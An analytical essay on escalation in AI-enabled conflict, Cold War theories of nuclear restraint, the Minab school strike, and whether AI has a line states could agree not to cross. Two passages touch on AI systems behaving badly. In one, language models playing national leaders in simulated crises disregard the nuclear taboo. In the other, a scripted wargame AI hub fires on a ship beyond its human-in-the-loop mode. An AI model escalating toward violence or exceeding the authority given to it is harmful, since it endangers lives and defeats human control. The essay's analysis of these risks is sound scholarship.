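# Escalation in AI-enabled conflict, and whether nuclear restraint carries over

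## Escalation and the places where AI enters military decisions

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Most theory about it dates from the Cold War, when strategists studied how a limited clash between the United States and the Soviet Union might end in a nuclear exchange. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one common explanation is that everyone can tell whether nuclear weapons have been used. Artificial intelligence is entering warfare far less conspicuously, through software that sorts intelligence, drones that partly steer themselves, chatbots that officers consult, and operations that governments do not admit to.

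### What counts as escalation

Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues wrote RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) for the US Air Force after a series of war games in which the fighting escalated out of control. In their account, a conflict escalates when somebody crosses a threshold. In the full sense, a threshold is a line between kinds of conduct that both sides recognise, such as an international border or the first use of nuclear weapons, and crossing it changes what they expect next. But thresholds exist only in people's minds, and sometimes only one side sees the line. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian leaders saw the first cruise missiles of the campaign as a major escalation. Better intelligence would not always prevent such surprises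 because, as RAND points out, a government may have no view on whether an act is escalatory until it happens. This may also be true of acts involving a technology as new as AI.

Escalation happens in three ways. One is deliberate escalation, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Germany hoped to strangle the British war economy and accepted the risk that angry neutral states would join the other side.

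Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and kept going north. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had missed the message. Chinese troops entered the war late that year, and two more years of attrition followed. Historians long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the provocation was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.

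Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The case also shows that accidental escalation can lead to deliberate escalation, since both the Berlin raid and the Blitz were deliberate.

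The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can deter deliberate escalation with threats, but when an opponent does not foresee the consequences of its actions, the remedy is information. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, good training and clear orders. These remedies can conflict, since putting forces on high alert may deter an attack but also make an accident more likely.

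### Ladders, dominance and the incentive to strike first

The best-known description of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. The 2026 feature *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes the ladder as starting with a cold war without violence, climbing through conventional fighting, reaching limited nuclear use around rung 15 and ending in a mindless nuclear "spasm". More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons and few describe purely conventional force, so Kahn gave the least detail to the conventional fighting in which armed forces are now using AI.

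A state has escalation dominance when it can escalate in ways that hurt its opponent and the opponent cannot do the same in return. A state can gain it by having a weapon that the other side lacks. Morgan and colleagues treat it as an aspiration more than a realistic aim, because even a much weaker enemy usually has some way to escalate, and because success can be dangerous. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of this danger in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, where the United States uses AI so much better than China that it is rapidly winning a war over Taiwan, which would put China under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

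The ladder image is also misleading because people climb ladders deliberately, while states sometimes escalate without meaning to. RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep slope, where it is easier to slide down than to climb back up.

The risk of escalation depends partly on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Between nuclear powers, this stability rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its missiles to survive can wait to find out what is happening. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war in Europe could destroy that trust. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. Soviet leaders would see their warning system and retaliatory force shrinking,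 and might launch their nuclear weapons while they still could.

Posen's argument is one reason to worry about AI even when it is used outside nuclear weapons systems. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer observe in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that conventional and nuclear forces often share the same satellites, launchers and command systems. The United States, for example, uses its early-warning satellites to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Software that makes a conventional strike or a cyberattack more effective can therefore look to the other side like a threat to its nuclear deterrent.

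### Four points of entry

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan lists military uses of AI, from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to routine office work. Four of the places where AI enters military decisions bear most directly on escalation.

In the recent wars, AI has entered military decisions most widely through decision-support systems, which sort information, propose targets or recommend actions to a human who decides. They combine satellite pictures, drone video, database entries and other data into a single map or ranked list for the staff. Their characteristic danger is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. SIPRI adds that a recommendation may push a commander towards acting when nobody can inspect the reasoning behind it. The Israeli military used one such system,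 Lavender, to identify Hamas targets in Gaza; some reports put its error rate at around 10 percent.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many drones called autonomous don't meet this definition, because a person still picks the target and software handles only part of the flight. Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries where the enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and aircraft. The United States is developing fleets of small, cheap drones with AI on board to create what planners call a "hellscape" for a Chinese fleet on its way to Taiwan.

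AI also enters military decisions through large language models, which are trained on text, answer questions, and can recommend or take actions. An officer can ask one anything, including what to do next, so it is closer to an adviser than to a targeting tool. The general commanding US forces in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. The line between language models and decision-support systems is already blurred, since a targeting system may contain a language model.

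The last place is covert action, in which the sponsor intends to hide its role or be able to deny it. AI can help with breaking into computer networks and producing propaganda. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out the act and on whose orders, is difficult for the victim. False content can do damage in a crisis before anyone traces it. During the short conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, misinformation, some of it AI-generated, flooded social media on both sides and, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, pushed both towards more aggressive positions.

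For most of these uses, governments offer the same reassurance that a human stays in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take a specified action until a person approves it. How much control this gives the person depends on which action the rule covers. An army can require a person to order every launch and still let software draw up the whole list of targets. The rule also does not specify how many minutes the person has to decide, what they can see besides the recommendation, or whether anyone expects them to refuse.

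In a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, American staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders who had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate a fleet's defences. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group kept it in human-in-the-loop mode, however bad the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew. A scripted failure is not evidence of how often real systems fail, but it shows that choosing human-in-the-loop mode keeps a person in control only if the system stays within that mode. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that, at a minimum, a system must never exceed the authority a person has given it.

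### Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the decision-support system with the best-documented record in war. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture, and staff use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to directing forces. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

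In the war in Ukraine, the United States has used Maven to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces, who also have their own system for coordinating artillery fire. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, one of the Ukrainian firms that supply drones, told Military Times that the company builds semi-autonomous models and deploys them on the front line.

There is less public information about Venezuela than about Iran. IBTimes UK's *US at Fault for Bombing Iran School, a Targeting Error* cites Washington Post reporting that Claude and Maven had become integral to real-time targeting support in both countries, but this claim about general use does not tie either system to a particular strike. US officials have confirmed that the 2026 bombing campaign in Iran made wide use of both systems. Because of one strike, officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry have also described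 how Maven handled the target lists.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the two had separate walls and entrances.

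There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike, though President Trump has said he did not think so and his government has not publicly accepted blame. By March, a US official had confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial review pointed to an American strike, probably the result of an intelligence error. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

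The fullest account of the strike on the school comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They say two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Guard facility. The site was entered into Maven under that label and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven had cut the time staff needed to work on the target lists from hours to several minutes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for limiting civilian harm. His cuts reduced the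 team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these units reviewed the site before the strike.

AI's contribution is much less clear. The same officials say that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected warnings about stale information that never came, though nobody has explained why they expected them. Three sources gave CNN a conflicting account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts about outdated intelligence, but senior officers ignored repeated warnings for the sake of speed. Former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed people and the old data that people had fed into the system. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software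 to be at fault. It has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

No public evidence shows that Claude played any part in selecting this target. Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the UN Security Council in November that the United States had used Maven and Claude on the day of the strike to prioritise targets and provide coordinates. But he was citing "published reports", according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), so his speech is not independent confirmation. It is also not known how long any reviewer spent on the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that settles little if the human was working very quickly from a bad list. The Pentagon's report could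 help answer some of these questions, but in October officials were planning to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

In all of these accounts, the software could have worked exactly as its makers promised and still carried an old mistake through to a launch faster than the remaining staff could catch it. The United States made this error against a much weaker opponent. In 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, causing a diplomatic crisis. Relations were fairly friendly then and China's forces were much smaller, so a similar mistake today might start a war.

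The nuclear threshold is about as clear as thresholds get, yet Cold War planners still worried that somebody might mistake a very large conventional bomb for a small nuclear one. The use of AI has no distinctive explosion to reveal it. Months of investigation have not produced an agreed account of what the software contributed at Minab, and an adversary watching from outside would have had far less evidence. Nuclear restraint developed around one visible line, and it is unclear what restrains a technology spread across target lists, drones, advice to generals and operations that nobody admits to.

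## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

Whether nuclear restraint could carry over to some uses of AI depends partly on why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Scholars disagree about the reasons. Their main explanations are fear of retaliation, a taboo, a tradition of non-use that serves states' own interests, a convention that grew up around the clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and luck. Each explanation implies different conditions under which restraint would fail.

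### Five explanations

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. A government that expects a nuclear reply has good reason not to strike first, even if the strike would help on the battlefield. This predicts restraint between nuclear powers and much less towards countries without nuclear weapons. But the United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, both against enemies without nuclear weapons, and neither used its own. Defenders of the explanation reply that such an enemy may have a nuclear-armed ally, and that using the weapons once would encourage others to use them later.

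*Nuclear Shibboleths*, by the political scientists Goddard and Larkin (2025), points out that fear of retaliation combines two ideas. The first is that nuclear war would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is enough to deter. The second is credibility, meaning that an opponent has to believe the threat is serious. The first can hold without the second, as when President Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation against aggressors in the 1950s. Such retaliation would certainly have been devastating, but critics doubted that any president would choose national suicide over a limited defeat.

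In a 1999 article and a 2007 book, Nina Tannenwald argued that nuclear restraint rests on a taboo as well as on fear of retaliation. The taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is illegitimate, whatever its military value. Her cases include the Korean War. As Goddard and Larkin summarise it, many in Eisenhower's administration believed atomic weapons could halt the Chinese, but Eisenhower worried about how people at home and abroad would react. If Tannenwald is right, we should expect leaders to hold back even when a nuclear strike would help them and nobody could strike back.

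T.V. Paul prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition. He argues that states avoid using them out of habit and self-interest, because a state that broke with decades of practice would damage its reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Such a tradition allows exceptions, since a government that thought it was about to be destroyed might decide that its reputation no longer mattered.

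In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) put more weight on convention. He argued that nuclear weapons are different largely because everyone perceives them as different, and each side expects the other to treat their first use as momentous. If so, restraint should follow the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which everyone can see, even where that line makes little military sense.

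The last explanation is luck. A nuclear war might have started by mistake on several occasions, and perhaps it was chance that none did. If so, eighty years without nuclear use are weak evidence that restraint will continue.

### Why a small nuclear weapon still counts

Schelling traces how American leaders, who at first resisted the idea, came to treat nuclear weapons as a category of their own. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about moral inhibitions on using the atomic bomb and urged his colleagues to break down this "false distinction". That October he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Within weeks Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. In 1955 he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military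 targets as one would use a bullet.

Schelling thinks these statements were more exhortation than policy, and they did not work. A tacit convention can be harder to abolish than a treaty because there is no document to renounce. By September 1964 President Johnson was saying there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". After 19 "peril-filled years" without nuclear use, he said, using one would be "a political decision of the highest order". The number of years impressed Schelling. Johnson was treating non-use as an investment that had grown over time and that a single explosion could destroy.

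It is not obvious why this should apply to small weapons. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could make a nuclear weapon less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. A navy might use one against a submarine far out at sea, or an army might use one to block a mountain pass, with few if any civilian deaths. Schelling found that people gave two kinds of answer when asked what would be wrong with that. Some took it as an axiom that nuclear weapons were different, and thought that anyone who needed to ask would not understand the answer.

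Others argued for a bright line against using any nuclear weapon, because once armies had used one, there would be no natural place to stop. Unlike a rule allowing only small weapons, a rule against any use would not require both sides to agree on what counts as small in the middle of a war. People sometimes compared using a small nuclear weapon to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink.

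Strategists call a threshold a firebreak if it tends to stop conflict below it from spreading above it. The dispute over the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings, was mainly about such a firebreak. Opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use the bomb because it was less destructive, and that this would weaken the firebreak. The Carter administration did not put it into production. Experts were just as hostile to a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw them reject it unanimously without feeling any need to explain why.

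Nor is this way of thinking peculiar to nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, Chinese bombers based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before going on to attack American forces, so that the raids came from inside Korea. The Americans, for their part, never bombed the airbases in China. The two sides had signed nothing, and the detour made no military difference, but it kept the fighting on one side of a line that both could see. (Armies also left poison gas unused on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War.)

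A state may respect a convention while denying that it exists. Throughout the 1960s, the Soviet Union officially held that any war in Europe would be nuclear. Yet it spent large sums on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in the war it claimed to expect. Schelling calls this arms control, as real as if the two sides had signed a treaty.

He thinks convention is only part of the explanation. The cases of restraint he discusses at length, such as Korea and Afghanistan, involved opponents without nuclear weapons, and he thinks the superpowers spared each other mainly because they feared retaliation. He also admits he does not know what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb against China in Korea. The horror might have strengthened the convention, or nuclear weapons might have come to seem like a useful way to shorten wars.

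### Accurate weapons and the rival predictions

The explanations for nuclear restraint have different implications for newer nuclear weapons, which can be more accurate and less powerful. The main American land-based missile, the Minuteman III, has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. Crews can set the B61-12 bomb to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, and its guided tail may bring it within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. The lower figure assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which limits fallout.

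If leaders hold back because of the damage a nuclear war would do, small nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, because they do less damage. The same is true if leaders hold back mainly because nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, which is a separate moral objection from the taboo. According to the credibility argument, small nuclear weapons make nuclear use less likely, because an opponent is more likely to believe a threat that its maker could bear to carry out, so nobody needs to carry it out. If a true taboo holds leaders back, these weapons should not change the likelihood of use, because the taboo covers nuclear weapons of any size.

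Goddard and Larkin add a fifth possibility, that people will argue about what the norm means and the outcome will depend on who wins. Campaigners for a nuclear ban describe the weapons as inhumane and indiscriminate. This argument is effective, but someone who can claim to have built a discriminate nuclear weapon could get around it. The moral line could then separate precise weapons from imprecise ones instead of conventional from nuclear, which would permit some uses of nuclear weapons. Schelling's convention seems to me vulnerable to the same process, since it consists of shared perceptions, which people can change by arguing.

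### What the public would accept

Tannenwald's evidence came mostly from archives. From about 2013 other researchers turned to surveys, reasoning that if the taboo is a widely shared moral belief, ordinary people should hold it. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and varied how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one. Support for the nuclear option rose dramatically when it had the better chance of destroying the target. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, a concern that matches Paul's account of a tradition rather than Tannenwald's account of a taboo.

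Two of the three researchers then designed a harder test, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), respondents read about a ground war against Iran in which the United States could fight on to victory and lose 20,000 American lives, or try to end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Some respondents were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others two million. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, almost half of those given the two million figure preferred the strike, and 59 percent said they would approve if the president had ordered it. Approval was about the same among those given the lower figure.

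Another version of the survey let respondents end the war without an invasion or a nuclear strike, on terms that kept Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader. More than 40 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* attributes this to a hunger for vengeance. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

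*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed version of the experiment, which put the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers the ground war would kill. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8 percent when the scenario did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. For a strike that would kill two million, the share rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Even when the scenario predicted 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike.

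Until expected American losses reached 8,000, support for the strike differed little whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or two million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people stop feeling the difference between very large numbers of deaths. Some respondents reasoned in ratios instead, and one thought that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was "ok". People who endorsed at least five of eight punitive views, on matters such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who endorsed none or one.

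These results count against the view that the public finds nuclear use unthinkable. Still, even when expected losses were largest, only half of the 2024 respondents chose the smaller strike and about a third chose the larger. The scenario also removes most of a real government's reasons to hesitate, because respondents know that the bomb will end the war and save the troops, and Iran cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lawfare describes similar experiments in the United States and India, where 37 to 54 percent supported the bombing even when a foreign country did it, but none of those targets had nuclear weapons either.

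Survey answers change with the information respondents receive. Goddard and Larkin report that when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment with questions about law and ethics, they found that norms against targeting civilians did significantly constrain opinion. Support for nuclear use also falls when respondents learn about its disadvantages. In a survey of Russians, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which is hard to explain except by an aversion to the weapon itself. The public seems to have a nuclear aversion, but a weak one that gives way when the stated benefits are large and certain.

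### What officials did in wargames

The public doesn't decide whether to order a nuclear strike, even if it would approve of one. In a 2018 study, Reid Pauly looked at people closer to that decision, using declassified records of Cold War wargames. In these structured simulations of conflict, American officials and other members of the strategic elite made the decisions. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Their recorded reasons included fear of retaliation and, as Goddard and Larkin note, concern about gaining a "warmongering" reputation.

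In surveys, a large minority of Americans, and sometimes a majority, accept nuclear use against a country that cannot retaliate, but elite players in the wargames mostly avoided it. One reason may be that survey respondents spend a few minutes on a scenario whose outcome is guaranteed, while the players faced opponents who could surprise them. The two groups also lived decades apart. Wargames are also imperfect evidence, because nobody dies in them and players may choose their words with colleagues listening.

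The officials' concern for reputation does not settle the argument between Paul and Tannenwald. A leader with no moral objection of his own may still hold back because other people object, in which case the taboo affects him through self-interest. Oddly, though, the officials feared disapproval from a public that tells pollsters it would approve of nuclear use. Perhaps they were thinking of foreign governments, or overestimated how strongly their own citizens felt. Either way, a norm can restrain leaders even when it is weaker than they think.

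### B-59 and Petrov

Surveys and wargames are both about deliberate use. Two famous Cold War incidents were about something else.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, and could not tell whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other veterans have disputed how close the captain came to firing. If Orlov's account is right, the torpedo may have gone unused partly because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine rather than another in the flotilla.

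On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he was not sure. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the system. Ground radar showed no missiles. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and it is impossible to know how his superiors would have responded if he had reported an attack.

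Neither story shows much sign of the taboo. It forbids using nuclear weapons first, but a Soviet launch in 1983 would have been retaliation as far as Moscow knew, and the captain of B-59 may also have thought he would be retaliating. Fear of retaliation did not straightforwardly help either, because it makes a government want to launch before enemy missiles arrive. Petrov relied on his understanding of how a nuclear war would start and on his suspicion of the warning system.

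Restraint since 1945 may not have been only luck, because both incidents involved experienced people whose job was partly to exercise judgment, and states can choose to keep such people in place. But the incidents limit how much norms can explain. A norm may well stop a leader from choosing nuclear war, yet may not restrain a leader or submarine captain who believes that it has already begun.

### The taboo in 2026

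Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has shown much less restraint in threatening to use nuclear weapons than in using them. Vladimir Putin has warned that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect its existence as a state, its sovereignty and its independence, and has used such threats to discourage Western support for Ukraine. In November 2024 he approved a revised nuclear doctrine that widened the stated conditions for nuclear use. But he has not used nuclear weapons, even when his forces were retreating in late 2022.

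The taboo may explain why Russia has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none of its own. But Putin also had to consider how the United States and its allies would respond, whether China and India would turn against him, and whether a nuclear strike would have achieved much on a long front. The case is therefore consistent with each of the main explanations. Russia's nuclear threats are also mixed evidence about the taboo. They make nuclear use a more ordinary subject of conversation, but they frighten people only because nuclear weapons still seem different from the weapons Russia has fired at Ukraine.

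Other evidence is mixed. Almost every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal. Goddard and Larkin count seventy states that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026 without using nuclear weapons, but that war began with a bombing campaign rather than the high-casualty ground invasion that leads survey respondents to support using them.

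### Five conditions for restraint

Together, the explanations rely on five conditions. There must be a discrete line that an act either crosses or does not. Crossing it must be visible, so that others can soon tell what happened and who did it. Both sides must understand a crossing in roughly the same way. States must fear the consequences, whether retaliation, uncontrolled escalation or disgrace. Finally, there must be a record of non-use that a state would be breaking.

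| Explanation | Discrete line | Visible crossing | Shared meaning | Feared consequences | Record of non-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Not needed | Needed | Helps | Needed | Not needed |
| Taboo | Needed | Helps | Needed | Helps | Helps |
| Tradition | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Convention | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Luck | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

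Fear of retaliation can deter a government even without a sharp line between permitted and forbidden acts, because damage comes in degrees and the prospect of a very large conventional attack may be enough. But it works only if the victim can see who attacked and so knows whom to punish. Of the norms discussed here, only a taboo could work in secret, because someone who sincerely believes that an act is wrong will avoid it even when nobody would find out, while someone worried about reputation may not. But a taboo restrains only those who have absorbed it, which is one reason to care that language models playing national leaders in simulated crises have often disregarded the nuclear taboo.

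Tradition is the most demanding explanation because it requires an existing record of non-use. A convention can form much faster. The Chinese pilots who landed in North Korea had no decades of precedent, only a border that both sides could see and a common interest in keeping the war from spreading beyond it. Luck requires none of the five conditions, and to the extent that it explains the past, a state could meet all five and still end up in a nuclear war by accident.

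## Whether AI has a line that states could agree not to cross

States cannot abstain from AI as they have from nuclear weapons, because their armed forces already use it for everything from ordering spare parts to guiding drones. Any line would have to prohibit a narrower act. Five candidates are worth testing: letting AI decide on nuclear use, killing without human approval, an AI-initiated cyberattack on nuclear command systems, attacks on civilian infrastructure, and building AI above a given level of capability. Each is judged by how many of the five conditions behind nuclear restraint it meets.

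### Five candidates

The most promising line is that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders said something similar in 2024. Governments also have a selfish reason to comply, since one that let software launch its missiles would risk destruction through a malfunction, even if nobody else knew about the arrangement.

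It is difficult to define what counts as a human decision. Kimball points out that states have no agreed definitions and no way of holding each other to account. Suppose software reports incoming missiles and lists three responses, and the president picks one within four minutes. Formally, a human has decided, but an outsider could not tell how much the software contributed, because it runs on some of a state's most secret networks.

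A ban on killing without human approval is also less clear than it looks, because a person can approve a single target, a type of target, or anything that moves in a certain area for the next six hours, and governments disagree about which of these is enough. There isn't much of a record of non-use either. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a sea mine explodes under whatever ship sets it off.

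Every nuclear power wants to protect its nuclear command systems, so a rule against attacking them might appeal to all of them. But spying on these systems and attacking them both begin with a break-in. Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have reasons to break in during peacetime to gather intelligence and in wartime to disable the enemy's forces. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examine the danger that China or the United States will mistake the other's intelligence gathering for preparation for an attack. James Acton writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a false alarm could also arise if malware meant for a conventional network spreads to a nuclear one, or if the victim blames the wrong country for the operation.

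Limiting the rule to attacks that AI initiates would only weaken it. A government that finds malware in its nuclear command network probably cannot tell whether a person or a program decided when to insert it, and has little reason to care.

Attacks on civilian infrastructure are much easier to notice, since people know when the power goes off, but states have a poor record of avoiding them. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) lists cases that include Russia's shutdown of part of Ukraine's electricity grid in winter and North Korea's WannaCry malware, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The laws of war protect civilian objects, but a power station that supplies a city often supplies an army base too, so an attacker can argue that it is a military target.

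The nuclear taboo is against using nuclear weapons, and nine states have built them without breaking it. A limit on AI capability would instead restrict what a state may possess. Capability also rises gradually, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Rivals can see large data centres from space, but they cannot see what the models inside are able to do. Some strategists propose threatening to sabotage a project that gets too far ahead, but this would still require a trigger that both sides understood.

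| Candidate line | Discrete line | Visible crossing | Shared meaning | Feared consequences | Record of non-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides on nuclear use | Yes for the launch order, unclear for advice | No | Fairly strong | Strong, even in secret | No known breach |
| Killing without human approval | Depends on what counts as approval | No | Weak | Weak | Broken by some defensive weapons |
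| AI-initiated cyberattack on nuclear command | Hard to separate from spying | Sometimes, and often late | Weak | Strong | Unknown |
| Attacks on civilian infrastructure | Matter of degree | Usually | Partial | Moderate | Broken |
| AI above a set capability | Matter of degree | Partly | Weak | Uncertain | None |

No candidate line meets all five conditions. A line at the decision to use nuclear weapons comes closest, but nobody outside the government could see a violation. Fear of retaliation, tradition and convention all depend on others seeing violations, so only self-interest and something like a taboo remain. Either can restrain a government even when its actions are secret.

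### Two identical missile strikes

Suppose a warship fires a missile at a coastal radar station and kills six technicians. An officer may have studied the software's recommendation and approved the launch, or the software may have selected the target and fired without anyone's approval. The flight path, the wreckage and the deaths would be the same in either case, so the country that owns the station could not tell from them whether a person approved the strike.

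The victim might find out in other ways, such as by intercepting messages or questioning a defector. A long series of strikes might also provide evidence, because a battery that always returned fire within half a second could not be waiting for a person. But a single strike shows no pattern, and in a crisis the victim may have to respond after the first one.

The victim of a strike would have little reason to believe the attacker's account of whether a person or software launched it. A government whose software fired by itself would want to claim that an officer had approved the launch, to avoid looking reckless, while one that had ordered the strike would be tempted to blame a software accident. The victim knows this, so it will probably judge the strike by what it destroyed.

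States cannot police a rule requiring human approval by watching the battlefield. Inspectors could in theory examine the software's records, but few governments would open their weapons to a rival, and an operator could alter the records first. The rule may still be worth having. Armies follow some rules that their enemies cannot check, often because commanders want to control their own weapons.

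### Poison gas and the argument from no single threshold

A pessimist could argue that states will not restrain their use of AI, because restraint requires a threshold that everyone recognises and AI has no single threshold of that kind.

AI has no single threshold, but the history of poison gas suggests that states could still agree on a line around part of the technology. In the 1930s chemistry was as general a technology as AI is now. Armies relied on it for explosives, fuel and medicines, and nobody could have said where its military use began. Yet the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, although both sides had large stocks of it and Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked.

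As with small nuclear weapons, Schelling thought a complete ban on gas was easier to keep than a partial one. The rule also depended on the weapon used, so it covered a gas attack that killed three soldiers but not a bombing raid that killed thousands.

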